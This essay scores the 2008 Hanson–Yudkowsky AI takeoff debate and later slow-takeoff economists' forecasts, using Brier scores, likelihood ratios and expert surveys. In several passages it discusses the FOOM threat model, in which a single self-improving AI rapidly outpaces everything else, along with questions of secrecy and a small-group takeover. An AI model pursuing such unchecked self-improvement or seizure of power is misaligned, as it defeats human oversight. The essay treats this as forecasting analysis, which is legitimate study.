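# How the slow-takeoff economists' AI forecasts have fared in the 2020s

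## Who expected AI to come late and slowly, and what did they predict?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, has argued since the late 2000s that artificial intelligence will eventually transform the world, but that this will probably take a long time and will happen in many small steps, by many developers. A few other writers, most of them economists, share parts of this view. Together they made an unusually detailed set of forecasts, most of them before the current boom.

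The forecasts concern human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can do, at comparable cost. Engineers could build it in two ways. One is to scan a particular human brain and make a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain would, called a brain emulation or "em". The other is to design and train a system without copying any brain, called de novo AI. Large language models such as those behind ChatGPT are an example of de novo AI.

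"Slow takeoff", the usual label for Hanson's side, means a gradual transition to advanced AI that is spread over the economy. This is a structural claim, which predicts how something will happen, including the order of events, how smoothly they unfold, who brings them about and their economic effect. It is not a timing claim, which predicts when something will happen, so a slow takeoff could begin next year or in two centuries.

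### The debate of 2008

Robin Hanson has worked in AI as well as economics. His George Mason University staff profile lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, a doctorate in social science, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He helped pioneer prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. In 2016 he published *The Age of Em*, a book about a world full of brain emulations.

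Hanson's opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two argued in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong's short wiki entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's institute collected their posts, a transcript of the live debate and some later material in a 2013 book of the same title, which is more than 700 pages long.

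Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he could think of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built a working hypertext system and showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computer tools could help people make better computer tools, and he ran a skilled team on that principle for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson explained this by arguing that a few key insights are never enough, because tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.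 He then asked why a lone AI that improves itself should be any more plausible than UberTool.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was new about an AI that can redesign itself. Engelbart's tools helped human engineers but didn't change their brains, whereas each improvement such an AI makes to itself also improves the system that makes the next one. He illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, distance grows linearly (dx/dt = c). If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered (dx/dt = kx), distance grows exponentially. He argued that human science has so far resembled the first case because the brains doing the research have a fixed design.

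This led Yudkowsky to the scenario he called FOOM, a fast, local increase in capability that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades. It ends with one AI far smarter than anything else around and able to produce in a short time advances that would take humans decades. He later allowed that his argument would still hold if FOOM took two years. Hanson objected that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

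On 18 November 2008 Hanson listed the points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed. Both thought machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century, though neither saw a strong case for the next few decades. Both considered emulation and direct programming feasible routes, and they differed modestly over which would come first. They disagreed much more about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

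Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up after human-level AI, with output doubling every week to every month. He found it hardest to believe that one machine would pull away from everyone else, doubling its abilities in perhaps an hour, far faster than rival teams could react.

### Why an economist would think so

Hanson described his style as applying standard methods to unusual topics. On his account, every forecast depends on an abstraction, a choice of which details to keep and which to ignore, and the right choice varies with the question. One needs a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, its weight and volume to work out what it costs to carry, and its price and the quantity sold to work out its place in the economy. Hanson chose the abstractions of growth economics for the arrival of machine minds. Yudkowsky's scenario is about a system whose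 capacity depends mainly on knowledge and whose growth suddenly speeds up because a feedback loop has widened. Growth economists have studied systems of that general kind for decades, and thousands of them have tested the models against real cases.

If AI is one more technology, it should advance mostly through many small improvements, and leaders should seldom get far ahead, because knowledge leaks. In one post, Hanson listed fifteen factors that determine how far the best firm in an industry gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when earlier wins make later ones easier. It narrows when firms share standards, buy inputs from each other and can see what their rivals are doing. He thought these factors explained why farming and industry had produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers than the origin of life, which seems to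 have left no trace of any competitor. Information had come to leak more easily, and he expected that to continue.

Hanson based his dates on trend projections for emulation and on the judgment of experienced AI researchers, most of whom told him that success by direct programming was many decades away. This is the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar past cases turned out, or from the judgment of people who have seen many of them, rather than from the details of the case at hand. His timing claims and his structural claims therefore rest on largely separate evidence, and a mistake in one set need not affect the other.

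Yudkowsky objected to the method's first step, which was to put brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category. He wrote that doing so very nearly finishes the argument. One can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died, or from the chemistry of the poison, without having seen a single case. Only the second kind of reasoning still works when the case is truly new. All the growth statistics come from a world in which human neurons run at one speed, and he would be indignant to find that progress had not sped up if the researchers were minds thinking a million times faster. Economists' models looked to him like collections of black boxes, each assumed to be roughly a person, when the point of AI is that someone can open the box and change the design.

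Hanson was puzzled by this complaint, since most critics tell economists that their models contain too little humanity. The agents in a typical model are so bare that an economist can barely tell whether they are people or AIs. He added that economists have detailed models of product improvement and that a better component for a mind is a product like any other. The dispute was over how easy such components are to improve and how much a better one adds, and so whether a few changes to the design of a mind can yield a huge gain or gains come only from a long accumulation of small ones. That is an empirical question, and neither man could settle it with the systems that existed in 2008.

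### Who else held parts of the view

Bryan Caplan, another economist, responded to the collected volume in a post for Econlib (2013). He agreed with Hanson that if a superintelligence came, it would come gradually and from many places at once, but he was surprised that Hanson granted the possibility at all. He argued that clever people, including those who study intelligence for a living, do not seem to make themselves cleverer, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. Caplan doubted that superintelligence would come at all and said he would believe it when he saw it, whereas Hanson's doubts were about when and how it would come.

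Tyler Cowen's scepticism is confined to the economy. In February 2025 Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, guessed that AI would add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He gave several reasons:

- Sectors that improve slowly, such as government and subsidised services, tend to take up a growing share of spending, and they will be slow to adopt AI.
- Other bottlenecks bind harder as AI gets better. Ten times as many good ideas for drugs help little while the regulator approves drugs at the old rate.
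- In many kinds of joint work the weakest member sets the pace, and that member will soon be the human.
- New technologies usually spread more slowly than even sophisticated observers expect. Electricity arguably took up to forty years, though Cowen thinks AI will be quicker.

Cowen insisted that none of this came from pessimism about what the models can do, so he could accept almost any date for human-level AI and keep his forecast. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and other mainstream economists reached similarly modest conclusions about growth without taking part in the debate over FOOM.

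Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts collected evidence on how often technologies make sudden jumps. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* cites her examples, among others, for the claim that individual technologies usually improve smoothly. Her group also interviewed Hanson in September 2019, and several of his forecasts below come from that interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

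The same essay describes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as taking over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson with a 2018 post, "Takeoff Speeds". Christiano made slow takeoff testable by predicting that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. His main reason is that whenever someone can build an impressive machine, someone could have built a slightly worse but still very useful one a little earlier. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that excels at it. Yudkowsky countered with the example of the nuclear bomb, which had no weaker predecessor that did a fraction of the damage. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

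Christiano also expected advanced AI much sooner than Hanson did, which shows that slow takeoff and late arrival are separate beliefs. Hanson held both, while Christiano held only the first. Someone could also expect a sudden takeoff, or FOOM, but not for two hundred years. A later arrival gives more time to prepare, but the speed of takeoff determines how much warning there is. In a gradual takeoff, governments and companies can see the transformation under way and test weaker systems before stronger ones exist, although the outcome then depends on competing interests. In a sudden takeoff, they have to prepare everything beforehand.

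### The predictions

These are the forecasts to compare with what happened. Each is in the forecaster's own words, except that the wording for the 2019 interview comes from AI Impacts' summary.

| Prediction | Date | Wording | Source | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is a century or more away | 2012, again in 2019 | "probably at least a century, perhaps multiple centuries away" | AI Impacts | Timing |
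| Emulation comes before de novo AI | 18 November 2008 | "about two to six decades, I guess emulation will come first" | Hanson and Yudkowsky | Structural (the order) and timing (the decades) |
| The present boom will go the way of earlier ones | 2019 | "the current AI boom does not seem different from previous AI booms" | AI Impacts | Timing |
| Progress is gradual | 15 November 2008 | "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" | Hanson and Yudkowsky | Structural |
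| Developers stay close together | 22 November 2008 | "info about progress should remain leaky enough to limit those leads" | Hanson and Yudkowsky | Structural |
| Intelligence needs many tools and much knowledge, not one method | 1 December 2008, again in 2019 | "AIs learn slowly now mainly because they know so little" | Hanson and Yudkowsky; AI Impacts | Structural |
| The economic effect is slow | 3 February 2025 | "half a percentage point a year" | Cowen | Structural |
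| Growth is very fast once human-level AI exists | June 2008 | "the new doubling time would be a week to a month" | Hanson and Yudkowsky | Structural |

The first row seems to conflict with the November 2008 list, where Hanson thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century. He was probably forecasting two different things. In 2008 he counted emulations as machine intelligence, and he expected them in two to six decades, or between 2028 and 2068. For the 2012 estimate he extrapolated from what AI researchers said about the pace of their field, so it was probably for de novo AI. Anyone judging Hanson's timing has to specify whether they mean emulations or de novo AI.

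Hanson also based his claim about leads on emulations. He imagined a race in which nobody would fund a trillion-dollar project with a 1% chance of success, but dozens of groups would try once the cost fell below a billion. The first success would attract enormous investment, even if it was expensive to run. Since he could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, he did not expect the leader to be much more than a year ahead. The remaining work would be cutting costs, mostly through small improvements. Even then, approval from regulators, acceptance by customers and the reorganisation of workplaces might take months or years.

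Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, objected that a project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies, all starting with the same aims, creating a cartel more cohesive than any in history. He thought a government that understood this would nationalise the firm. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay loyal, noting that twins fight and ideological movements split. He also expected profit-seeking projects to choose whom to scan mostly on the basis of sanity and earning power. The reasoning about leaks applies fairly easily to de novo AI, but the estimate of a one-year lead applies less well because it depended on there being few ways to emulate a brain.

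The row on tools and knowledge comes from a disagreement over Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, one statement at a time. Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, a program that could modify itself to some degree, and had concluded that AI lacked content and that architecture, the basic design of a system, was overrated. The table uses Hanson's paraphrase of this lesson. Hanson called it a reasonable view, but he did not claim that Cyc would succeed, and he said it gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI any time soon. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He saw intelligence as the ability to learn many things rather than a store of things already learned, and thought it depended mostly on deep insights about architecture. By 2019 Hanson's version of the claim was that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general.

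The forecasts in the last two rows, half a percentage point a year and a doubling every month, are very different but compatible. Cowen was writing about AI's effect on an economy in which people still do much of the work and slow down the rest, while Hanson's figure applies only after machines can replace them.

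## How can a forecast without odds or a deadline be scored?

Few of these predictions came with a probability, a deadline or a test that both sides had accepted beforehand. Hanson didn't say how to count "small insights" or how short a lead would have to be to show that leaks had limited it. Cowen gave a number, but checking it requires an estimate of how fast the economy would have grown without AI. The November 2008 list gives two probabilities for a sudden jump by a hand-coded AI, but no date for either.

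Loose wording lets readers fit a prediction to events afterwards. The LessWrong post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) compares this to a financial pundit who warns of trouble in the markets, adds that nobody can time a recession, and takes credit at every sell-off. To have a track record, it argues, a forecaster must publish forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

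The post was aimed at Yudkowsky, who had claimed that he came off better than Hanson in their debate. Yudkowsky replied that he did have a successful prediction. In April 2022 he had mocked users of the forecasting site Metaculus for bringing their date for an early form of general AI forward by five years, and had asked what they would be forecasting three years later. Within a month the date came forward by about another five years. A commenter, Eli Tyre, answered that a question is not a prediction, and that everyone would have forgotten it if the date hadn't moved. Another, artifex, pointed out that such dates jump around so much that a five-year drop within three years was close to certain. The Metaculus date for general AI was June 2036 at one point in July 2022 and July 2043 two months later. Even if Yudkowsky did make a prediction, he deserves little credit for it, because almost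 anyone could have made it.

### What a proper score needs

When a forecaster meets the four conditions, the forecasts can be scored with simple arithmetic. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The rule is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes q but reports p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

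Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to meeting these conditions. They had some difficulty finding a question to bet on, but settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. A gold medal would give Christiano a Brier score of 0.85 and Yudkowsky 0.71, while no medal would give them 0.006 and 0.026, where lower is better. One event can't distinguish skill from luck, and Christiano expected the result to be mostly noise. He also thought such bets put people off, because a position worked out quickly usually has flaws its owner hasn't noticed, and because it is easier to taunt someone for losing a bet than to boast about winning one.

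### Asking who would have been more surprised

A weaker method works without stated odds. Take something that has happened, and ask how probable it would have looked beforehand to a person who believed Hanson and to a person who believed his rival. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it gives the size of the shift in opinion:

odds after = odds before × P(observation, if Hanson is right) / P(observation, if the rival is right)

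With a likelihood ratio of 4 in Hanson's favour, someone who started out undecided should now put the odds that he is right at four to one, a probability of 80%. An observation with a ratio of 1 doesn't help to choose between the two, however striking it is. Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would matter enormously, so its growing importance in the 2020s doesn't favour either of them.

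*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, scored the debate in this way, though without quantifying the surprise. To avoid cherry-picking, it used one fixed text, the collected debate with its material from 2008 to 2013, and judged only predictions on which strong evidence had since come in. Most of these predictions appear more than once in the text, so few of the judgments rest on a single remark. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, from 2022, instead picked out forecasts by Yudkowsky that looked dramatic and overconfident, and admitted that a fuller survey would make him look better.

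The essayist found five predictions fairly easy to call. Yudkowsky won on Cyc and on AI coming before emulation. Hanson won on whether AI systems can share what they have learned, on whether one project's improvements help other projects, and on the importance of computing power. The results for two more, about the value of accumulated human knowledge and how widely simple designs generalise, depended on how one read the text. Overall, the essayist thought Hanson had done a little better, and could see a case for anything from a tie to a large win for him. Someone who gave Cyc a great deal of weight could call it a tie.

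The count of three to two probably overstates Hanson's lead. His first two wins are nearly the same win, since systems with similar designs can share both knowledge and improvements more easily. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the observations are independent given each view, and these two aren't. If they count as one, the score is tied at two, and the result depends on how much weight each call gets. The essayist gave Yudkowsky only a small point for emulation, because both men had given very wide ranges of dates. The essay also leaves out Hanson's forecast that human-level AI is a century or more away, which is the one most likely to count against him.

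Many commenters under the essay disagreed with its verdicts. One thought the essayist had read Hanson in ways Hanson wouldn't have accepted. This commenter took Hanson to expect that every skill would need its own engineering, in which case he should have been astonished that deep learning worked at all. The commenter also thought it generous to credit Hanson with foreseeing the role of computing power. Others would have sided with Yudkowsky on sharing. One of them did so because laboratories mostly train each new model from scratch, and also thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the list.

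Two later reviewers valued the exercise but had doubts about the material. One distinguished forecasters from astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that readers will later take for correct predictions. This reviewer suggested that if people still argue seriously over how a prediction turned out, it may have been astrology from the start. The essayist had some sympathy with this complaint, having found it painful to search 700 pages for clear predictions. The other reviewer thought the essayist had misread the current evidence in several places.

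Zack M. Davis had made a more general objection a year earlier, in the discussion under Jotto999's post. He wrote that explaining afterwards why events were less surprising on one's own view is not much harder than rationalising the view in the first place. I think this is the main weakness of the method, but it does not affect every prediction equally. For example, Davis quoted a sentence of Hanson's about Cyc that he thought language models had clearly falsified.

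Christiano reviewed the debate in the same thread and reached a different overall verdict. He thought Yudkowsky's view had done better but did not have a clear upper hand, because AI had come to require billion-dollar projects and a takeover by nine people with a clever program looked less likely than ever. He and the essayist agree that emulation counts against Hanson and that the need for huge resources counts against Yudkowsky. They differ mainly over which other questions to include and how much weight to give each, so the verdicts on single predictions are more reliable than any verdict on who won overall.

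### What seven years without human-level AI are worth

The forecast about dates is the simplest example of the method. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, noted that Hanson put human-level AI a century or even several centuries away, compared with the 50 years that AI researchers gave. We can represent his view as a mean wait of 200 years and compare it with the view of a rival who in 2019 gave a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2040. For both, we assume that the chance of arrival is the same every year, and we count the seven years from the end of 2019 to the end of 2026.

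On Hanson's view, the yearly chance of human-level AI arriving is 1 in 200, so the probability of no arrival in the seven years through 2026 is (1 − 1/200)⁷, or about 0.97. On the rival view, the probability of no arrival halves every 21 years, so over the same period it is 2^(−7/21), or about 0.79. The likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.79, or about 1.2. If nobody has built human-level AI by the end of 2026, someone who began with equal odds on the two views should raise the probability of Hanson's from 50% to 55%. If it still hasn't arrived, the ratio will reach 2 in about 2044 and 10 only after 2100. An arrival by the end of 2026 would be much stronger evidence, because its probability is about 0.03 on Hanson's view and 0.21 on the other, a ratio of six to one against him.

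Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, worked out a fuller version for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. He also assumed a constant yearly chance, but treated its size as unknown, so each year of failure lowers the estimate. If the estimate for the first year is 1/m, the estimate for the next year after N failures is 1/(N + m). Davidson started the clock at the end of 1956, which gives 64 failures by the end of 2020. Over that period, a starting estimate of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 164, while one of 1 in 1,000 falls only to 1 in 1,064. Davidson concluded that past failure alone can't justify putting the chance of human-level AI by 2036 below 5%. People with lower figures must have thought the problem very hard from the start, or be relying on other evidence, such as the weakness of current systems.

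The score has to depend mostly on that other evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of an AI able to do a programmer's full day of work by 2026 was 10% on Hanson's view and 50% on the rival one. If such an AI appeared by then, the evidence would count five to one against him. Combined with the 1.2 in his favour from non-arrival, the ratio would be about four to one against him.

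If the yearly chance of success is constant, there can be no such evidence, because researchers are no closer to success in the fiftieth year than in the first. Hanson reviewed Davidson's report in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), and a constant chance conflicts with his own account of invention. If a technology needs thousands of small insights, the first attempts have almost no chance, and the odds improve as the insights accumulate. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of Davidson's report, described a similar pattern in the history of inventions, in which early attempts were hopeless and success became possible fairly abruptly once the prerequisites were in place.

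Dropping the assumption of a constant chance makes non-arrival even less informative. Suppose the rival's probability follows a bell curve centred on the end of 2040 with a standard deviation of ten years. Seven years without arrival then have a probability of about 0.94 on that view and nearly 1 on Hanson's, so the ratio falls from 1.2 to below 1.1. Decades of failure no longer show that success is far off, since everyone should expect failure until the threshold is close. The better evidence is how much of the distance researchers have covered and how fast they are covering the rest. Davidson's reply to the general objection was that more realistic models gave him similar results, because the inputs matter more than the mathematical form. But he deliberately left out how good current systems are, which is the most useful thing to know on Hanson's account of invention.

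### Four verdicts

Since the probabilities are mostly reconstructions, a score to two decimal places would be false precision. Four verdicts are enough:

- Held: events have settled the question as the forecaster predicted, and a believer in the rival view would have been clearly more surprised.
- Failed: events have settled it the other way, and the forecaster's own followers should have been the more surprised.
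- Leaning, for or against: the evidence favours one side, but later events could still reverse it, or the result depends on a disputed reading of the words.
- Not yet testable: the prediction concerns conditions that don't exist yet, or the evidence so far is about equally probable on both views.

Each part of a prediction needs its own score. "Emulation comes first, in two to six decades" predicts both an order and a range of dates, and either could be wrong without the other. Some predictions can also be proved wrong long before they can be confirmed. If the count starts in 2012, Hanson's estimate that human-level AI will take at least a century can't be confirmed until 2112, but it would be proved wrong if human-level AI arrived sooner.

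## Is human-level AI still a century away?

Hanson's figure of a century or more comes from a blog post he wrote in August 2012. That summer he presented a paper at UAI, an AI conference. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that described short, simple videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing an important event in the video. Hanson thought this was good work on a very hard problem, but that there was still a long way to go.

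In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that over the previous twenty years, the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from their starting point to human-level ability. A few others at the conference who had spent twenty years in the field roughly agreed, and none of them had noticed any acceleration.

He then extrapolated from that pace. A field that covers a fraction f of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years would need 20/f years to cover all of it at the same pace. That is 200 years at 10% and 400 at 5%. Twenty of those years had already passed, so between 180 and 380 remained, which puts human-level ability somewhere between 2192 and 2392. Hanson put it more loosely, expecting "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries", if progress continued at its current rate.

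For the next five years he put the same question to experts he met at conferences and private events. He asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because fields picked in hindsight would mostly be the successful ones. The last column below shows the straight-line calculation for each answer.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left at that pace |
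|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few UAI attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | Steady | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 80 |
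| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Speeding up | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slowing | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Speeding up | 380 |
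| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer | 0 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Speeding up | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Speeding up | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

Peter Norvig, then at Google, also answered in 2014 but gave no percentage. He agreed with Cardie and Faltings, and said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that answering deeper questions still had far to go.

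The answers range from zero to almost four thousand years, so any single date depends on how many of these fields human-level AI needs. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that it arrives when the median subfield does, and calculates a wait of 372 years from 2020, which gives a date of 2392. An answer of 5% in 2012 implies the same wait, because 400 years minus the twenty already past and the eight between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson gave two to four centuries for half of the subfields and thought a broadly capable AI would probably take longer, because it would need most of them.

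AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* says in its summary that only one researcher observed acceleration, but the column on pace in its table lists four, probably because nobody updated the summary as answers came in. Everyone who commented on pace in 2012 called it steady. The last three people to comment, in 2015 and 2016, all saw acceleration within the previous two to five years, when deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, was taking over the field. Hanson's straight-line forecast left out the acceleration these respondents reported.

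### The same question with a larger sample

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it. It used 107 of the 111 answers, excluding those from people who said their field had already reached human level. The same extrapolation gave a median of 36 years from 2020 to reach human-level performance, or 2056. Of the respondents, 67% said progress was speeding up.

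Hanson suggested that his dates were later because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. The 2016 data partly support him. Answers from the eight respondents with that much experience implied a wait of 142 years, compared with 24 years for the 69 respondents with less than ten years' experience. But 142 years is still far below Hanson's 372, and eight people are a very small sample.

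It isn't obvious that veterans judge the future better, either. Suppose, with invented figures, that a field covers 2% of the distance in fifteen years and another 8% in the next five. A veteran reports 10% in twenty years, and at that pace the remaining 90% would take 180 years. A newcomer who saw only the last five years would expect it to take about 56. Both describe the history accurately, but the veteran's average includes the slow years. AI Impacts also allowed for the opposite explanation, that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen.

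Researchers asked directly for a date had long given much earlier ones than Hanson's percentages implied. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, listed nine possible explanations for the difference. Hanson might have found people who worked in slow subfields or were hard to impress. He asked in conversation, and the answers agreed with his own views. Researchers naming a date might be as overoptimistic as people usually are about their own projects. They might also expect a few fast subfields to produce human-level AI without the rest, or think of steady exponential growth as "no acceleration".

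The 2016 survey asked for dates as well as percentages, and the median direct answer was 40 years, which is also 2056. Other ways of asking gave less consistent results, but the match suggests that much of the difference came from whom Hanson asked rather than how he asked.

Hanson still preferred his question. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that people who are asked about AI in general think abstractly and neglect the messy details, whereas someone who has spent twenty years on a particular problem remembers everything that didn't work. He added that researchers gave dates about twice as far away when asked when most people would lose their jobs as when asked when computers could do nearly everything. This is a fair reason to distrust the direct answers, but it doesn't make the percentages reliable, because a person can remember every obstacle and still be wrong about how quickly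 researchers will overcome them. Hanson said that past experience is a guide only while researchers are working with similar tools, people and incentives.

### What the straight line assumes

Extending the line assumes that each future year will bring as much progress as a past one, but past years came with rapidly growing resources. The computing power available to AI researchers rose roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before Hanson's post. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁶ over another 372 years.

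One published objection to Hanson's method, based on a more careful version of this calculation, is that the method implies an absurd amount of computing. If the world economy grows 3.5% a year for 372 years, it will have about 10⁵ times as much money to spend on the largest training run. If the price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar will buy 10⁴⁸ times as much, for a total of 10⁵³ times as much computing. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, so the forecast implies that human-level AI will need something like 10⁷⁶. That is far more than evolution could have used to produce human brains, and more than ordinary computers could have performed using all the sunlight that ever reached the Earth. The remaining 95% of the distance can't plausibly require that much, so the percentages must measure something that doesn't grow in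 a straight line.

Savings show how this could happen. One dollar growing at 10% a year takes 241 years to become $10 billion. It reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, after 217 years, and the remaining $9 billion takes only 24 more. Someone who extrapolated linearly from the first tenth would expect to reach $10 billion in about 2,170 years, nine times the actual figure. The evolution of brains may have followed a similar pattern. Few people would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was 90% of the way to a human's, yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary time had passed.

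A defender can reply that computing power isn't the bottleneck, since researchers with unlimited computers would still need to work out what program to run. If so, years of research may be the right unit after all. Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he has suggested that better algorithms come largely from better hardware, which lets researchers try ideas that previously needed too much computing power.

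His better reply is to measure the remaining distance in doublings of the economy instead of years. Progress would then be proportional to the logarithm of the resources, so exponential growth in resources would produce a steady pace. But in the years after 2012, the computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold increase took three years instead of twenty. If each thousandfold increase still covers 5% of the distance, the 380 years that remained in 2012 shrink to 57. Nobody could keep up tenfold annual growth for 57 years, so on these assumptions it would take longer. The change of unit still removes most of the 380 years, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is close.

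### Analogy, language and grasping in 2026

The straight line can also be tested directly, because it implies how far each field should have come by now. Mitchell's estimate of 5% in twenty years is a quarter of a percentage point a year, which would put analogical reasoning about 8.5% of the way to human level by 2026. Language would be about 33% of the way there by Cardie's estimate and 15% by Kautz's, and robotic grasping would still be under 2%.

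ARC-AGI is the closest thing to a standard test of analogy. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new one. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the original version. The newest version replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the foundation released this version in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. Developers aim at well-known tests, so these scores probably overstate how well the models reason by analogy elsewhere. Even if they overstate it by a lot, they are very hard to reconcile with 8.5%.

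AI's use of language has improved at least as much. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and raised almost three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Persuasion is only one use of language, and a persuasive system can still make factual mistakes. But people now routinely use chatbots to answer deeper questions, a task on which Norvig thought AI had far to go in 2014.

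Robotic grasping still lags behind language. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. That would have been remarkable when Dollar gave his estimate, though he had already noticed progress accelerating. But the company acknowledged that its system still made frequent mistakes. Controlling a pair of hands is part of what a human mind does, so this gap counts against any claim that human-level AI has arrived. Language models could learn from an enormous stock of existing text. There is no comparable stock of recordings of hands at work, so progress in language may be a poor guide to how soon robots will catch up.

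The extrapolation gets the verdict "failed". It was meant to describe the typical subfield, but fourteen years later, analogy and language are many decades ahead of its projection. Dollar's estimate may still prove reasonable for his own field. Hanson did make his forecast conditional on rates of progress staying the same, and they didn't, but a forecaster who bases a date on a constant rate is responsible for that assumption.

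### The advice to wait

Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had beaten the best human players by September 2019, but this hadn't changed Hanson's mind. He told AI Impacts that every AI boom had produced demonstrations that amazed people at the time, and that AlphaGo seemed no more of an outlier than the biggest advances of the previous seventy years.

Because he expected AI to need many small advances, he also rejected the idea that human-level AI has a constant 1 in 200 chance of arriving each year. He argued that the total time would vary little, perhaps by 10% either way, which makes an arrival in the next five years much less likely than a constant chance implies. This is a bolder forecast than "a century or more", because it nearly rules out an early arrival.

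He therefore argued that most work on the risks of AI should wait, because people would know more later and could put more money into the problem. He saw no sense in building up a research field far in advance, which he compared to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought a few people should always be checking whether it was time to start, and that ten might be enough and a hundred probably would be. He preferred setting up a system to track progress, so that others would know when to begin. He also worried that decades of false alarms would lead the public to ignore a real one.

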